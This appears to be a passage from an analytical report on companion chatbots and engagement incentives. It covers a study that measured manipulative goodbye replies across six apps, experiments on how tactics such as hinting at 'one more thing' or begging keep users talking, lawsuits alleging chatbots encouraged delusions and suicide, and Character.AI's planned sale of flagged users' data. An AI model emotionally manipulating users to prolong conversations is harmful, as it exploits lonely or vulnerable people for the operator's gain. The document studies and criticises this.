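### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps have a more direct reason to prolong conversations, because they make money from people who come for company, through ads, subscriptions and extras. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and others, includes a test of how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was manipulative.

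| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the apps that sold no premium add-ons. This fits the idea that commercial pressure matters, but it is only one app. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, since Chai carried ads and had a lower rate than Replika, which had no ads.

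The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish and is based on the other five apps, where 374 of 1,000 replies were counted as manipulative under a broad definition. About a third of the manipulative replies made the user feel that they were leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Without those replies, the figure would still be about 25% or slightly higher.

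The study also can't show that the companies planned these replies. A developer may have instructed the model to keep users talking, or the model may have picked up the behaviour in training. On Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy.

The experiment with 1,161 adults measured the effects of such replies. The table combines its results with those of a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read an exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

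| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective manipulative reply to a goodbye led people to send about 14 times more messages than a neutral reply did. The ratio is so large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no messages; the difference was about three messages and 80 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

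The last column matters most for the companies' incentives. Begging or grabbing the user's arm would probably drive away some customers, so a company has a commercial reason to stop it. Hinting at "one more thing" kept people longest without making them more likely to want to quit. If real customers react the same way, companies can't rely on complaints or cancellations to reveal the most effective tactic.

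### The companies' replies and the cost of restraint

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but a return visit looks the same in the records whether the person found the chatbot useful or tried to stay away and failed.

There is some evidence that OpenAI accepted less engagement for the sake of safety. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Experts interviewed by the *New York Times* agreed that it was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by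 the end of the year.

OpenAI also began letting people choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT. This may suit most users, but those most attached to a warm chatbot are also likely to choose the friendlier personality. The newspaper did not report how many people had left because of GPT-5, so the effect of the safety changes on ChatGPT's use is unknown.

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, a central part of its service for them. The company called its measures more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Families had already sued it, so the ban is weak evidence of what a company would do without legal pressure. Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, a policy it announced in a Super Bowl commercial. This gives up revenue but also helps it attract customers who dislike ads.

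### Who can check the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the largest log studies described so far, using conversations on their own services. Outside researchers have mostly worked with chats that users donated. Donors know that someone will read their chats, and people in a crisis may be unlikely to volunteer.

Outsiders don't need a company's help to open accounts and test a chatbot's replies, as De Freitas and his colleagues did, or to recruit people for a randomised trial. These methods can show how a chatbot behaves and how it affects the participants, but not how many users a company flags, how many it misses, or what happens to people after the company responds.

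To check OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, for example, outsiders would need a random sample of about 143,000 users to find 100 people with possible signs. Some mental health professionals told the *New York Times* that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both estimates could be right, because most people who are prone to delusions won't show signs of a delusion to a chatbot in a given week.

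### What gambling's remedies would require

Gambling researchers have proposed that companies test their detectors on the same data. Ghaharian and colleagues argue that this would also help careful companies, which currently can't prove that their systems are better than others. AI developers already publish scores on shared tests of coding and other skills.

A chatbot test set would need donated conversations and a clinician's assessment of each donor. It would also need a much higher share of people in difficulty than a random sample contains, which would make every detector's precision look better than it would be on a real service. The organisers would also have to publish an estimate of each detector's precision in real use, or companies could advertise the higher figure.

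Spain's plan for a common gambling detector run by the regulator relies on records of bets and deposits, which every operator can put into the same format. A chatbot regulator would have to deal with conversations in many languages, and collecting them would give the state access to people's private thoughts. It would be safer to have each company run an official classifier on its own computers and report only the totals. A regulator could start more simply by requiring companies to report how many people they flag, how quickly they respond and how many of those people they flag again a month later.

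The gambling companies that shared their records with Forrest and McHale did not let the researchers compare companies. A rule on access to chatbot data would need to allow such comparisons and let researchers publish results without the company's approval. It would also need stricter privacy protection, because details in a conversation can identify a person even after names are removed. Researchers could analyse the chats on a secure system and take away only statistics.

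**Independent trials** may be the easiest remedy to adopt, because chatbot companies already test new versions by giving them to some users and not others. An outside team could choose the measures of harm in advance and analyse the results. With a million people in each group, about 700 in the comparison group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the trial could reliably detect a change of about 15% in that number. Researchers could also ask a random sample from each group about sleep, loneliness and time with friends, which ratings and return visits don't measure.

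### Lawsuits, inquiries and the sale of Character.AI

For now, much of the outside pressure on chatbot companies comes from legal action under general consumer law. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

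The US Federal Trade Commission has also ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. That is much broader than problematic use, but investigators with these powers can demand internal records that researchers can only request, such as the results of tests on users. The investigators may not publish what they find, and a court case can take years.

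Character.AI faced lawsuits from families and states before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had accused it of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that legal costs contributed to the company's failure, but that its filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without them.

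If a company with a detection system goes bankrupt, its records of which users it flagged may be sold. In the bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to sell its users' chats along with the service, and 42 attorneys general objected. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general say the company had promised never to sell such data, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

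In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court still has to approve the sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026) says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The new owner could use a list of adults flagged for problematic use to offer them help, or to find the people most likely to pay for a companion they can't give up. A company could reduce the risk of such targeting by deleting risk scores once it no longer needs them, and regulators could bar any buyer from using the scores for marketing.
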